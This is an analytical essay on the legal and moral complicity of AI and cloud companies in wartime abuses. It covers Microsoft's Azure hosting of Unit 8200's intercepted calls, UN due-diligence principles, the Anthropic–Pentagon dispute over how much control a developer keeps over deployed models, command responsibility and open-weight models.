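According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Leaked documents indicate that the unit told Microsoft it planned to move up to 70 percent of its data there, including secret and top-secret material. The documents apparently never state the project's ultimate purpose. An Israeli intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told exactly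 what it was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out", since the unit had said it was running out of space for audio files. Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity.

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, and checking the results against its own targeting systems. On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its cloud or AI technologies to target or harm people in Gaza. The company also acknowledged selling the military advanced AI and cloud services during the war (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*).

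The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft conceded that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds. But the intercepted calls that journalists described three months later were stored on Microsoft's own servers, mostly in the Netherlands.

Arab News reported that the May finding rested on assurances from staff in Israel, which executives at the American headquarters later doubted. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, concludes that the review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least."

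In May 2025, Microsoft's managers at headquarters knew that their customer was at war and that journalists, UN officials and rights groups accused it of a pattern of serious abuses. The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister six months earlier. Some staff in Israel probably knew more about what was on the servers. There is no public evidence that the managers in America strongly suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it, as wilful blindness requires. However, according to Globes's *Israel uses Microsoft Azure to spy on Palestinians* (2025), a senior Microsoft source told the Guardian that the company had demanded that Israel not use its technology to identify targets. A company that makes such a demand has seen the risk and so has a reason to check whether the customer complied.

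The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published their joint investigation on 6 August 2025, based on 11 sources and the leaked documents. They reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls, and that the project's internal goal was "a million calls an hour". By July the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's Dutch servers, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though outsiders can't tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Others said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

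Microsoft answered that it had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians through its services. After 6 August it could no longer say that, because it had an allegation specific enough for its own staff to check. The allegation named the unit, the country where the servers were and the kind of data on them. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling.

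On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that Microsoft's review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's article, including evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

From then on, Microsoft's senior managers had good reason to believe that the customer had used their servers for mass surveillance, but this does not show that they knew they had helped with unlawful killings. Storing millions of private calls seriously violates privacy, but it is a different wrong from bombing a family, and an army can use an intercepted call to find a legitimate target. To show that Microsoft knowingly aided war crimes, a prosecutor would also have to prove that the recordings substantially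 assisted unlawful strikes and that particular managers knew it. Sources said that officers used the recordings to plan strikes, so it is a serious possibility that the recordings assisted unlawful ones, and the company had to look into it.

### Looking without reading the customer's data

Smith said that Microsoft had never read the ministry's content, because it respects its customers' privacy. The reviewers used only the company's own records, such as financial statements, emails and internal documents. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments.

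Microsoft cited the privacy of an intelligence agency as a reason not to check whether the agency was violating the privacy of millions of people. Critics can fairly call this reason convenient. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* argues that developers should monitor their systems for military use. It dismisses privacy objections to monitoring as an attempt to bypass responsibility, since nearly every technology company makes money from user data.

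Microsoft's general rule against reading customers' content is poor evidence of wilful blindness, because the rule has an honest purpose. Hospitals, banks and newspapers also keep data on Azure, and they would be right to leave if Microsoft opened their files whenever someone made an accusation. Wilful blindness means taking steps in order *not* to know, and Microsoft had its rule long before anyone accused Unit 8200.

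But the rule is a weaker excuse than it seems, because Microsoft found its evidence without reading anything. It looked at how much storage and AI services the ministry was using, and it had all those figures in May. According to the leaked documents, the Israeli military used Azure's machine-learning tools 64 times as much in March 2024 as in September 2023. A rise like that doesn't prove crimes, since it is consistent with a lawful war, but it gives a supplier a reason to ask the customer what it is doing, and to stop supplying it if the customer will not answer. Microsoft eventually asked, when it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms of service.

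### What a notice letter changes

The day after Smith's announcement, six rights groups wrote to him and Nadella. In Access Now's *Microsoft must come clean on its role in Israel’s war on Gaza*, they argued that Unit 8200's history made the risk of complicity "foreseeable and preventable", so Microsoft could not escape responsibility by saying it had been unaware. They asked for the review's full findings and a plan to compensate Palestinians. According to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025), Microsoft was planning to reply by the end of the month when the groups published the letter on 10 October.

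A more formal letter, Abolitionist Law Center's *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (2025), followed on 2 December. It told the same two executives that Microsoft and its officers risked civil and criminal liability for aiding genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. To prove knowledge, it listed court rulings, arrest warrants, UN findings and protests by Microsoft staff, some of whom the company had fired. It also listed services that Microsoft had apparently not withdrawn, including messaging services for Ofek, the air force unit that manages a database of potential targets, and 19,000 hours of engineering support that it had sold to the defence ministry for 10 million dollars.

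A notice letter affects what a court can believe about help a company gives after receiving it. An executive who has received the letter cannot claim never to have heard of the problem, and one who then refuses to look into it starts to resemble Jewell. In a large company, different people each know a different part of what is happening, and a letter can overcome this by putting the whole allegation before the people who can end the contract. The letter does not make its allegations true, however, and it cannot turn help the company has already given into knowing help.

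An executive who reads the letter and honestly disbelieves it would still have a defence under the knowledge standard, although a jury would want to know what the executive did to check. A letter that identifies a unit, a service and a use is much harder to dismiss than one that only accuses a company of supporting a war.

By that measure, the December notice is uneven. Its account of Unit 8200 and Ofek is specific enough to investigate, but messaging software probably contributes little to any one strike, no matter how much Microsoft knows about Ofek's work.

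The notice also overstates some of its legal claims. In January 2024, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, found that the Palestinians' right to protection from genocide was plausible. The notice says the court found it "plausible" that Israel was committing genocide, but Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, later said that it had not decided whether the claim of genocide was plausible. The notice also warns of prosecution at the ICC but relies on the knowledge test from Furundžija, although the Rome Statute's rule on aiding requires that a person act with the purpose of facilitating the crime. An executive's lawyers would look for mistakes like these, because each one makes it easier to argue that the executive had reason not to believe the notice.

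On 7 May 2026 five of the six groups wrote again to complain that, although Covington had finished its review, Microsoft had neither published the findings nor answered their questions (Access Now, *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*). Soon afterwards the press reported that Microsoft had fired the general manager of its Israeli subsidiary. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the signatories, objected that the public should not have to infer whether the firing was connected to the investigation (EFF).

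The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced changes to its human rights procedures in June 2026. The findings in Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* were the same as those of September. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of its acceptable-use and national security policies and how it applies them, and more guidance for employees. It also described a new channel for staff to report concerns anonymously, and said it would re-examine how it handles security clearances outside the United States.

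The last two changes address the apparent failure of May 2025, when staff in Israel seem to have known things that headquarters did not. If secrecy rules prevent a cleared employee from telling her managers what a customer is storing, the managers can truthfully say they don't know, but only because they accepted a contract on those terms. IHRB reports that Microsoft also moved its Israeli subsidiary under the management of Microsoft France.

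The summary gives outsiders little more information. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out that nobody examined what the military had stored, and that the summary does not mention the departures in Israel. So Microsoft closed the investigation with good evidence that its customer had used its servers for mass surveillance, but without trying to learn whether the recordings had helped to kill anyone unlawfully. Its managers have been on notice of that possibility since at least August 2025.

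### The duty to enquire

Criminal law seldom requires a supplier to investigate its customers, but the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) expect every company to do so. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously that year, and although they are not binding law, Microsoft and many other companies have publicly accepted them. They centre on due diligence, the checks a company makes to find, prevent and answer for harm connected with its business.

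What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved.

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A developer unlawfully collects private calls to train a model | Stop, and repair the harm |
| It contributes to the harm | A developer adapts its model to sort calls that an army has collected unlawfully | Stop contributing, use its leverage over the army, and help to repair the harm |
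| The harm is directly linked to its products | An army that bought an ordinary translation service uses it on those calls without the developer's help | Use its leverage over the army, and consider leaving |

If Microsoft's engineers worked with Unit 8200 every day to tailor Azure to its needs, as the leaked documents suggest, the company probably contributed to the surveillance. If the unit bought standard storage and concealed its purpose, the surveillance was only linked to Microsoft's products. Whether Microsoft owes anything to the people whose calls were on its servers depends on which of these happened, and the company did not specify this in its summary.

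The UN human rights office advised in 2017 that a bank that learns of abuses linked to a client and does nothing for a long time may eventually be contributing to them. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that ignores a well-founded notice letter may end up contributing to a harm that began without its help. The letters therefore have more force under the Guiding Principles than in criminal law, where an executive who sincerely disbelieves them can still avoid liability.

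Companies should investigate the effects of their business more thoroughly in wars. The UN Development Programme's *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (2022) warns that a business can worsen the conflict itself, for instance by exacerbating tensions or sustaining violence. A company should therefore study the conflict, work out how its business affects it, and act on what it finds. For an AI supplier, that would mean asking which units will use the model and for what, and asking again when a war begins. Human Rights Watch argues that Microsoft had ample reason to do this, given the length of the occupation and years of public reporting on it.

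In 2022, Israel's justice ministry warned that French and German laws require companies to check for human rights violations in their supply chains, and that courts might order cloud providers to restrict services to Israel, according to +972 Magazine. If Israeli officials could foresee such legal claims, Microsoft's lawyers presumably could too.

Leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of a customer that causes harm. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that has leverage should use it, and one that has too little should try to get more, for instance by acting together with other suppliers. If that fails, the company should consider ending the relationship, weighing how severe the harm is, how crucial the relationship is to its business, and whether leaving would itself hurt people. If it stays, it should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm.

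Microsoft ran the servers, so it could switch off the services, but it could not make the unit stop recording calls. According to press reports that Microsoft cites, the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. The rights groups allege that Microsoft helped to transfer the data from Europe to Israel. If so, Microsoft ended its part in the surveillance while making it easier for the unit to continue.

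The groups' May letter asks Microsoft to leave "responsibly" and to make sure that the military can't use any remaining technology for abuses. Giving the military months of notice would let it copy everything, while deleting its data overnight would alarm other customers and might destroy evidence of crimes. Microsoft might do better to freeze the account, keep its own records for any court that wants them, and refuse to help the military move elsewhere.

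### The Albanese report

Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on human rights in the Palestinian territories, made the most sweeping use of these principles against technology companies. In a report published on 30 June 2025, she accused technology firms of "aiding and abetting" apartheid and genocide by supplying Israel with drones, AI-powered targeting systems, cloud computing and biometric databases. According to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft admonished for role in facilitating Gaza genocide*, she argued that companies including IBM, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Palantir would have withdrawn long ago if they had done proper due diligence.

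Albanese relied heavily on the ICJ's advisory opinion of July 2024, which found Israel's presence in the occupied territories unlawful. In her view, companies have since had a responsibility to withdraw from any dealings connected with the occupation. On that view, due diligence can have only one result. She also treats very different suppliers alike. Companies that run a population database, store intercepted calls or build targeting software contribute in different ways to different wrongs, which is why the Guiding Principles distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it and being linked to it.

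Her charge of aiding and abetting is also harder to prove than her charge of poor due diligence, because it requires evidence of what particular people knew. The due diligence charge requires only that the companies could have found out and did not try hard enough, and companies with their resources can hardly say they had no way to find out.

Israel's mission in Geneva called the report "legally groundless, defamatory and a flagrant abuse of her office". On 9 July the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced sanctions against Albanese, partly because she had written to American companies and urged the ICC to investigate their executives. He described her letters as threatening and her accusations as extreme and unfounded. The Washington Post reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had told employees discussing the report that the word "genocide" was deeply offensive to many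 Jewish people, and had called the UN "transparently antisemitic".

IHRB says that Palantir has responded to its critics by consistently calling reports of its involvement inaccurate and by saying that some of its activities predate the war. Yet the company is openly proud of its ties with the Israeli military. In June 2025, Microsoft still publicly maintained that it had found no evidence of harm.

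Except for Palantir's and Microsoft's, these replies address Albanese, the UN or the word "genocide", not what the companies had checked. Whether Microsoft knew what was on its Dutch servers does not depend on whether the charge of genocide is correct. Microsoft's own findings three months later support Albanese's complaint about due diligence in that case, though they do not show that the company aided genocide.

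### What makers of civilian AI can foresee

Microsoft had a contract with a defence ministry, so it knew whom to ask. But a company that releases a general-purpose model may have no military customer. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* deals with developers in this position.

*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* argues that a developer's responsibility for a use depends on whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen it, even if it didn't. Suppose someone has built a machine that kills a stranger if you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If you don't know about the machine and happen to breathe at that rate, you are not to blame for the death. But if you throw a rock at someone's head, you can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. The paper argues that developers who release capable models are like the rock thrower, because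 four outcomes are foreseeable.

- Fighters will use civilian AI in active conflict, for example by pairing a commercial drone with image-recognition software to find targets.
- They will use it for support, such as logistics, propaganda and sifting through data from phones.
- It will blur the line between civilian and military objects, so that a civilian AI system, and perhaps its users or developers, could become a target.
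- States and armed groups will use it for hostile acts short of war, such as disinformation campaigns.

A developer may have little to do with the military use of its model. In a demonstration video, for example, Palantir connected an open model from the research group EleutherAI to battlefield data and had it suggest courses of action. There is no evidence that EleutherAI designed the model for war. The Guiding Principles fit such cases badly, because they link a company to harm through its business relationships, and a group that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no relationship with the people who use it.

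A developer who foresees any of the four outcomes knows only in general terms that people will use AI in conflict. That is much less than knowing that a particular army will commit a particular type of crime, so it cannot by itself make the developer an accomplice to a war crime. It is still a reason to take precautions, and the paper proposes three.

A developer can first test how much a model adds to the abilities of different users. For example, a panel of college students and a panel of experienced military commanders could each try to plan an operation with the model's help. If the students do nearly as well as the commanders, the model has given amateurs a dangerous skill, and the developer can try to make that use harder before release. The developer would learn a good deal about what terrorists and militias could do with the model, but less about what it would add to a professional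 army, which has its own experts and wants the model mainly for speed.

The second precaution is to hide watermarks in a model's weights and output so that investigators can trace a misused system to its developer. According to the paper, there were no known watermarks of this kind in model weights, but also no obvious technical barrier to making them. Watermarks would help only after a system had been misused, and those in the weights would help only if investigators could obtain the model, which an army is unlikely to hand over.

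Finally, developers should monitor their systems for conflict-related use and report it to a clearinghouse where governments and companies would share information about threats. Monitoring would have been the most useful of the three in a case like Unit 8200's, since the customer was using a hosted service. But the paper proposes that governments lead the reporting, and it mostly considers users whom governments would like to stop. If the user is a government's own army or a close ally's, the developer would be reporting to an authority that may already know about the use and approve of it.

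## How much control over its model must a developer have?

A developer often can't monitor how an army uses its model, because it can no longer see the model in use. This lack of control doesn't rule out criminal liability, since a person can aid a crime without having any control over it. But control does affect how much help a developer keeps giving after delivery, whether it can be liable for failing to act, and how much it is to blame if it doesn't withdraw.

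### What a developer can see, change and stop

A developer's control depends mainly on where the model runs and who maintains it. Contracts differ, so the table describes typical cases.

| Supply arrangement | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom military system | A good deal, if its engineers work alongside the users | The software, through updates the military accepts | Updates and support, though installed software may keep running |
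| Hosted service | How much the customer uses, and the content if its own rules allow | The model, at any time | The whole service |
| Copy on a closed network | What the military or the integrator tells it | The next version | Future versions and support |
| Open weights | What users or journalists publish | Nothing that users have already downloaded | Nothing that users have already downloaded |

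A company cannot switch off a copy of its model on a closed network the way Microsoft switched off services to Unit 8200, but it may still be closely involved. According to SIPRI, armies that lack the technical knowledge to manage an AI system may depend on the supplier's advice while using it. By giving that advice, the supplier's staff learn things about the work that they could not learn from logs.

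The version of Claude on the military's closed networks may differ from the one the public uses. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to provide custom models for national security customers. A company that customizes a model for such customers has a chance to decide what that model will and won't do.

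A developer's training decisions still affect how a model behaves after delivery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. So a developer can prevent some uses that it will never see. But it has to decide in advance which uses to block, and a model that refuses to help plan an attack on a hospital will still help if the user's records call the hospital a barracks.

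### The dispute over "privileged access"

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued in two American courts about how much control a developer keeps over its model. The Pentagon had excluded Claude as a supply chain risk after Anthropic would not agree to allow every lawful use of it, and Anthropic sued. According to Batt (2026), in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight*, the Pentagon argued at a hearing in March that developers keep "privileged access" to their models even in armed conflict, because the models need "constant tuning". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael also cited Anthropic's ability to alter the model's guardrails and weights.

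Anthropic denied this. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public-sector business, told the court that the company has no back door or remote "kill switch", and that its staff cannot log into a military system to change or disable a model during an operation. He also said that Anthropic can provide updates only if the government and its cloud provider approve them, and that it cannot read what military users type (AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026)). In April the company made the same argument in a 96-page filing to the appeals court in Washington (WJXT's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026)). It also pointed out that the Pentagon can test each model before deploying it (Axios' *Anthropic* (2026)). In the parallel San Francisco case, the Pentagon later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor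 access.

The appeals court nevertheless ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* likewise explains that the Pentagon needs AI systems it can have modified and upgraded. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list the case as still open in November.

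Anthropic and the court can both be right about the facts, because Anthropic described its control over the copy in use and the court described Anthropic's control over the next one. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the company could not have seen or stopped a particular strike in Iran. But it decides again to help whenever it supplies a new version, and by then it may know more about what the military did with the last one.

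The ruling has limited value as evidence in a complicity case. The judges applied a procurement law under which a supplier's good motives are irrelevant, and they asked whether Anthropic *might* interfere with Claude, not whether it shared responsibility for anyone's death. At the oral argument in May, two of them also treated the model's unpredictability as a risk in itself. Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Unpredictable behaviour is a reason to distrust a model, but it also suggests the developer has less control over it.

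In the lawsuit, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic could tune its model throughout the war, while Anthropic said it could see and change nothing. If Anthropic were sued over civilian deaths, the victims' lawyers would want to show that the Pentagon was right, and Anthropic's lawyers would repeat its earlier argument.

Michael's memorandum also shows how hard it is for a supplier to learn more by asking. A supplier that cannot read the prompts has few other ways to learn how a customer uses its model, and the UN's Guiding Principles expect it to ask. Yet the Pentagon treated a question from Anthropic as a security risk. Michael distrusted the company partly because one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which he took as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.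 According to media reports in the court record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

### Helping without control

None of the convicted suppliers controlled his customers. Van Anraat could not tell Iraqi pilots where to drop mustard gas, and Taylor was guilty of aiding the Sierra Leonean rebels whether or not they took his orders. The conduct element of aiding and abetting depends on the effect of the help, so a helper can satisfy it without being able to direct or prevent the crime.

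ICC judges use control to distinguish co-perpetrators from accomplices. A co-perpetrator's part is so essential that the crime would have failed without it. A developer that proves it had no such control over a strike has shown that it was not a co-perpetrator, but it may still be an accomplice.

Continuing involvement matters because a developer may learn more about how its model is used and still keep helping. If its engineers learn that an army uses a targeting model to pick family homes to bomb unlawfully, and then fix a fault in the model, they are helping while knowing of the crimes, even if the original delivery was innocent. A provider that hosts the model is most exposed, because its servers do new work for the customer every day.

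The Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March 2026, when the war in Iran had already begun. Anthropic then offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the transition, "with continuing support from our engineers". Such an arrangement is much closer to maintenance than to a finished sale. It would make Anthropic's staff accomplices only if the other elements of complicity were present, and there is no public evidence that they knew of any war crime.

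Coco notes that a person can aid a crime by omission, which raises the question of whether a developer could be liable for doing nothing. The leading example is Veselin Šljivančanin, a Yugoslav army officer who was responsible for prisoners taken from Vukovar hospital in 1991. In 2009 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges convicted him of aiding murder because he had failed to protect the prisoners after their military guards withdrew. They reversed the conviction a year later, when a new witness cast doubt on what he had known, but they left the legal rule in place. The rule requires both a legal duty to act and the means to do so. The laws of war gave Šljivančanin a duty towards his prisoners, but a software company ordinarily has no comparable duty towards people its customer may bomb.

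A provider that hosts its model may not benefit much from arguing that it merely failed to switch the service off. A prosecutor would answer that the company was supplying the service until it stopped. The prosecutor's description seems more accurate, since the company pays for the electricity, repairs the machines and sends the bills.

The power to withdraw counts morally against a company that has good reason to use it and doesn't. How much depends on what withdrawal would achieve. In February 2026, sources told Defense One that the military might need three months or longer to regain such a powerful tool on its classified networks (*It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*). Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that technicians can swap one model for another in minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much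 longer. On either account, Anthropic could have made the Pentagon's work harder by leaving, though it could not have stopped a strike already under way.

Anthropic had promised that it would help move the work to another provider and avoid disrupting military operations if the Pentagon chose to remove Claude. Soldiers who depend on a tool in combat can fairly expect some warning before they lose it. But a company that promises never to disrupt an operation gives up most of its leverage, including over an operation that turns out to be unlawful.

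### Are AI systems "digital subordinates"?

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by their troops that they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that the people who shape these systems, including developers, procurement officers and officers in the field, answer for them in the same way.

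They argue that real influence over targets has moved away from the battlefield. If a system like Lavender filters the population before any officer reviews the results, then whoever chose its training data and set its threshold has already made much of the decision. They call each of these people a de facto commander of one layer of the system, and they adapt a commander's three traditional duties to this role. The duty to train subordinates becomes a duty to design and test the system so that it complies with distinction and proportionality. The duty to intervene becomes a duty to monitor the system and be ready to override it. The third duty is to discipline subordinates, but disciplining a machine would be pointless, so investigators would instead use its records to find the people at fault.

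The proposal is attractive because it would make the mental element easier to prove. A prosecutor would have to show only that a developer should have known of a crime, not that it knew. Companies would then lose the advantage they now get from not looking for evidence of crimes.

Spadaro (2023) argues in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that the doctrine of command responsibility does not fit machines. The doctrine requires effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent crimes, punish them or report them to the authorities. To decide whether a commander had effective control, ICC judges have considered the power to promote, dismiss and discipline people, and to ensure that they follow orders. Those who compare autonomous weapons to subordinates point out that an officer can also withdraw or redirect an autonomous weapon. Spadaro replies that an officer can do this with any weapon,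 and that it does not make the weapon a subordinate.

She adds that a machine cannot fear punishment, and that a superior cannot hand it over to a prosecutor. The problem that arose in Minab also applies here, because the subordinate must have committed a crime and a machine has no state of mind. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who favour extending the doctrine, argue that the outward act should be enough, because a commander can be liable even when a subordinate has an excuse such as mental illness. Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptions for particular people, whereas no machine can form a criminal intention. Coco agrees that AI systems are tools, and that controlling an algorithm differs in kind from controlling people.

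Spadaro was writing about autonomous weapons, but her objection applies even more strongly to software that only recommends targets. Scharf and Bazzy themselves accept that decision-support systems do not make decisions autonomously. The officers who act on the recommendations are subordinates in the ordinary sense, but of the army rather than the developer.

The "should have known" standard would also be difficult to apply to developers. The Rome Statute reserves it for military commanders and people effectively acting as such, and requires more proof against civilian superiors. An engineer who cannot give soldiers orders is hardly acting as a military commander, so even a court that accepted digital subordinates might apply the civilian test. Scharf and Bazzy are right that the people who set a threshold can matter more than the officer who approves its results, but aiding and abetting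 already covers them if they knowingly assist a crime. If they do so unknowingly, legislators would do better to create an offence of reckless or negligent design than to treat programmers as commanders.

Under ordinary superior responsibility, a company's executives can still be liable for crimes their own staff commit. In 2000 the Rwanda tribunal convicted Alfred Musema, the director of a tea factory, partly as the superior of employees who had joined in the genocide. He had the power to dismiss them. Spadaro notes that the superiors of developers and programmers can likewise be liable for their subordinates' crimes. If an engineer knowingly tuned a model for unlawful strikes, and her manager ignored clear signs of it, the manager could be liable for her crime.

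### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up nearly all control over them. It cannot recall the copies, see who runs them or correct a dangerous fault in them. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, so restrictions that would remain in place on a closed network may not last.

The best-known military case, now two years old, is ChatBIT. According to Reuters, Chinese researchers built it by training an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta called the use unauthorised and dismissed the model as outdated, but it had no practical way to enforce its ban. A few days later, Meta opened Llama to American national security agencies and their contractors, whose copies would be equally hard for it to supervise.

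Since then Chinese developers have published strong models. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms manufacturer, had unveiled a military vehicle that used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These cases show military interest and some development work, but not that anyone used an open model in an unlawful attack.

Publishing a model is close to a perfect defence under criminal law. The developer's help ends on the day of release, when it probably knows of no particular crime, and nothing it learns later can turn that help into knowing assistance. Publication is a weaker defence morally. In Kadish's example, a police officer leaves his gun in a playground, and his wrong is giving up control of it. Similarly, if a developer could foresee that armies would use its model unlawfully, its later inability to stop them results from its own choice to publish.

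Suppose two developers each supply ten armies, and two of each developer's armies use its model for unlawful strikes. The first developer hosts its model, notices one army's strikes and cuts off that army's access. The second has published its model's weights and notices neither army's strikes. The second has contributed to more crimes, and by publishing the weights it chose to give up the ability to cut off either army. But if the first developer had noticed the strikes and kept the service running for the money, it would deserve more blame than the second, because it would have helped knowingly.

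Developers also have legitimate reasons to publish weights. Researchers can inspect the model, hospitals can run it without sending patient records to anyone, and small countries need not depend on a foreign company that may cut them off. An army also has reason to refuse a remote kill switch, since an enemy might find a way to use it. Giving up control is therefore not wrong in itself. The developer's blame depends on how dangerous the model was at release, how much of the danger the developer could foresee, and whether a safer arrangement would have served the same purposes. Publishing a model that can plan an air campaign is thus harder to justify than publishing a small translation model.

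### Who inside the company had a say

A company acts through its staff, who control different things. In *Are Programmers In or 'Out of' Control?*, a chapter on autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, Marta Bo argues that programmers can have causal control over a crime that happens long after they finish their work. She says this control begins during development and extends to the system's behaviour in use, as far as the programmers could understand and foresee the risk. If an engineer knows that her model mistakes tractors for missile launchers in farmland and ships it to an army that is fighting in farmland, she has control, in Bo's sense, over the resulting strikes on tractors. She does not have control over a strike that happens because an officer typed in the wrong coordinates.

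Causal control of this kind is not enough to make the engineer guilty, because a prosecutor must also prove the mental element. Bo's reply to Heller, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), acknowledges that accidents involving a system fall outside the definitions of war crimes when the people behind it have neither intent nor knowledge.

In a large company, it may also be hard to find anyone who contributed enough to be held responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. One person cleans the training data, another tests the model, a third negotiates the contract and a fourth installs the software. Scharf and Bazzy quote the worry that "no single actor will have contributed enough to the action to be blamed". *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* describes this diffusion of responsibility as a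 means of evading it. Coco adds a problem of many things, since vast and varied training data can influence a system in ways that no one person knows about or controls.

When many people contribute to a harm, prosecutors struggle to prove what each defendant knew. The number of people involved is a weaker moral excuse, because blame does not shrink in proportion to how many share it. The airmen who bombed Dresden could not each claim only an eight-thousandth of the guilt. In an AI company, a few executives bear most of the responsibility for a sale to an army, because they could have refused it. They decide whether to sell, on what terms and for how long, and they can order others to find out what they don't know.

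Engineers' responsibility depends on how specific their work is. A researcher who improves how a general model handles grammar contributes to everything the model does but can rarely foresee any particular use, whereas an engineer who adapts that model to rank targets knows what the work is for. Staff who cannot stop the supply, as Tesch's technician could not, can still refuse to do the work themselves, object in writing or resign. Batt goes further and argues that Anthropic's employees could face prosecution over the strikes in Iran. That would require proof that a particular employee knowingly helped with a particular crime or policy of crimes, and merely working at the company falls far short of such proof.

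Employees have more power when they act together. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven and around a dozen resigned, and the company let the contract lapse. Protests since then have met more resistance. Google dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In April 2025 Microsoft dismissed Ibtihal Aboussad, an engineer who had interrupted an anniversary event. She said nobody had told her that the company would sell her work to the Israeli military. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon, saying that domestic surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation.

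Resigning ends a person's own contribution, but it can also remove someone who would have objected to the next contract. Staying to argue is defensible while there is a real chance of changing the decision, but less so if the engineer keeps tuning the targeting model in the meantime. A senior researcher with several job offers also has less of an excuse for staying than a junior engineer whose visa depends on the job, because the researcher risks less by resigning.

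Microsoft disabled Unit 8200's services in September 2025, following months of staff protests and seven weeks after the Guardian's investigation. Outsiders cannot tell how much the protests contributed. Microsoft said it had dismissed protesters for disrupting its business, not for their opinions, and a company may reasonably object to people occupying an executive's office. But the protesters had been telling its managers since at least the spring that the Israeli military was misusing Azure, so those managers can less easily say that the August reports surprised them.

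## Do usage policies lower or raise a developer's culpability?

When Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, it could point to terms of service that already forbade mass surveillance of civilians. Most large AI developers have a usage policy that sets out what customers may and may not do with a model. Such a policy can help a company accused of complicity, because it suggests that the company did not want its model used for crimes. It can also hurt the company, because banning a use suggests that the company had foreseen it.

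### What five companies allow armies to do

Until January 2024, OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses. It then removed those words but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. In November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to American national security agencies but kept its military ban for everyone else. Google had promised in 2018, after its staff protested against Project Maven, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It withdrew that promise in February 2025. In *Code of War*, Bechrakis concludes from OpenAI's changes that such limits are "evolving commitments".

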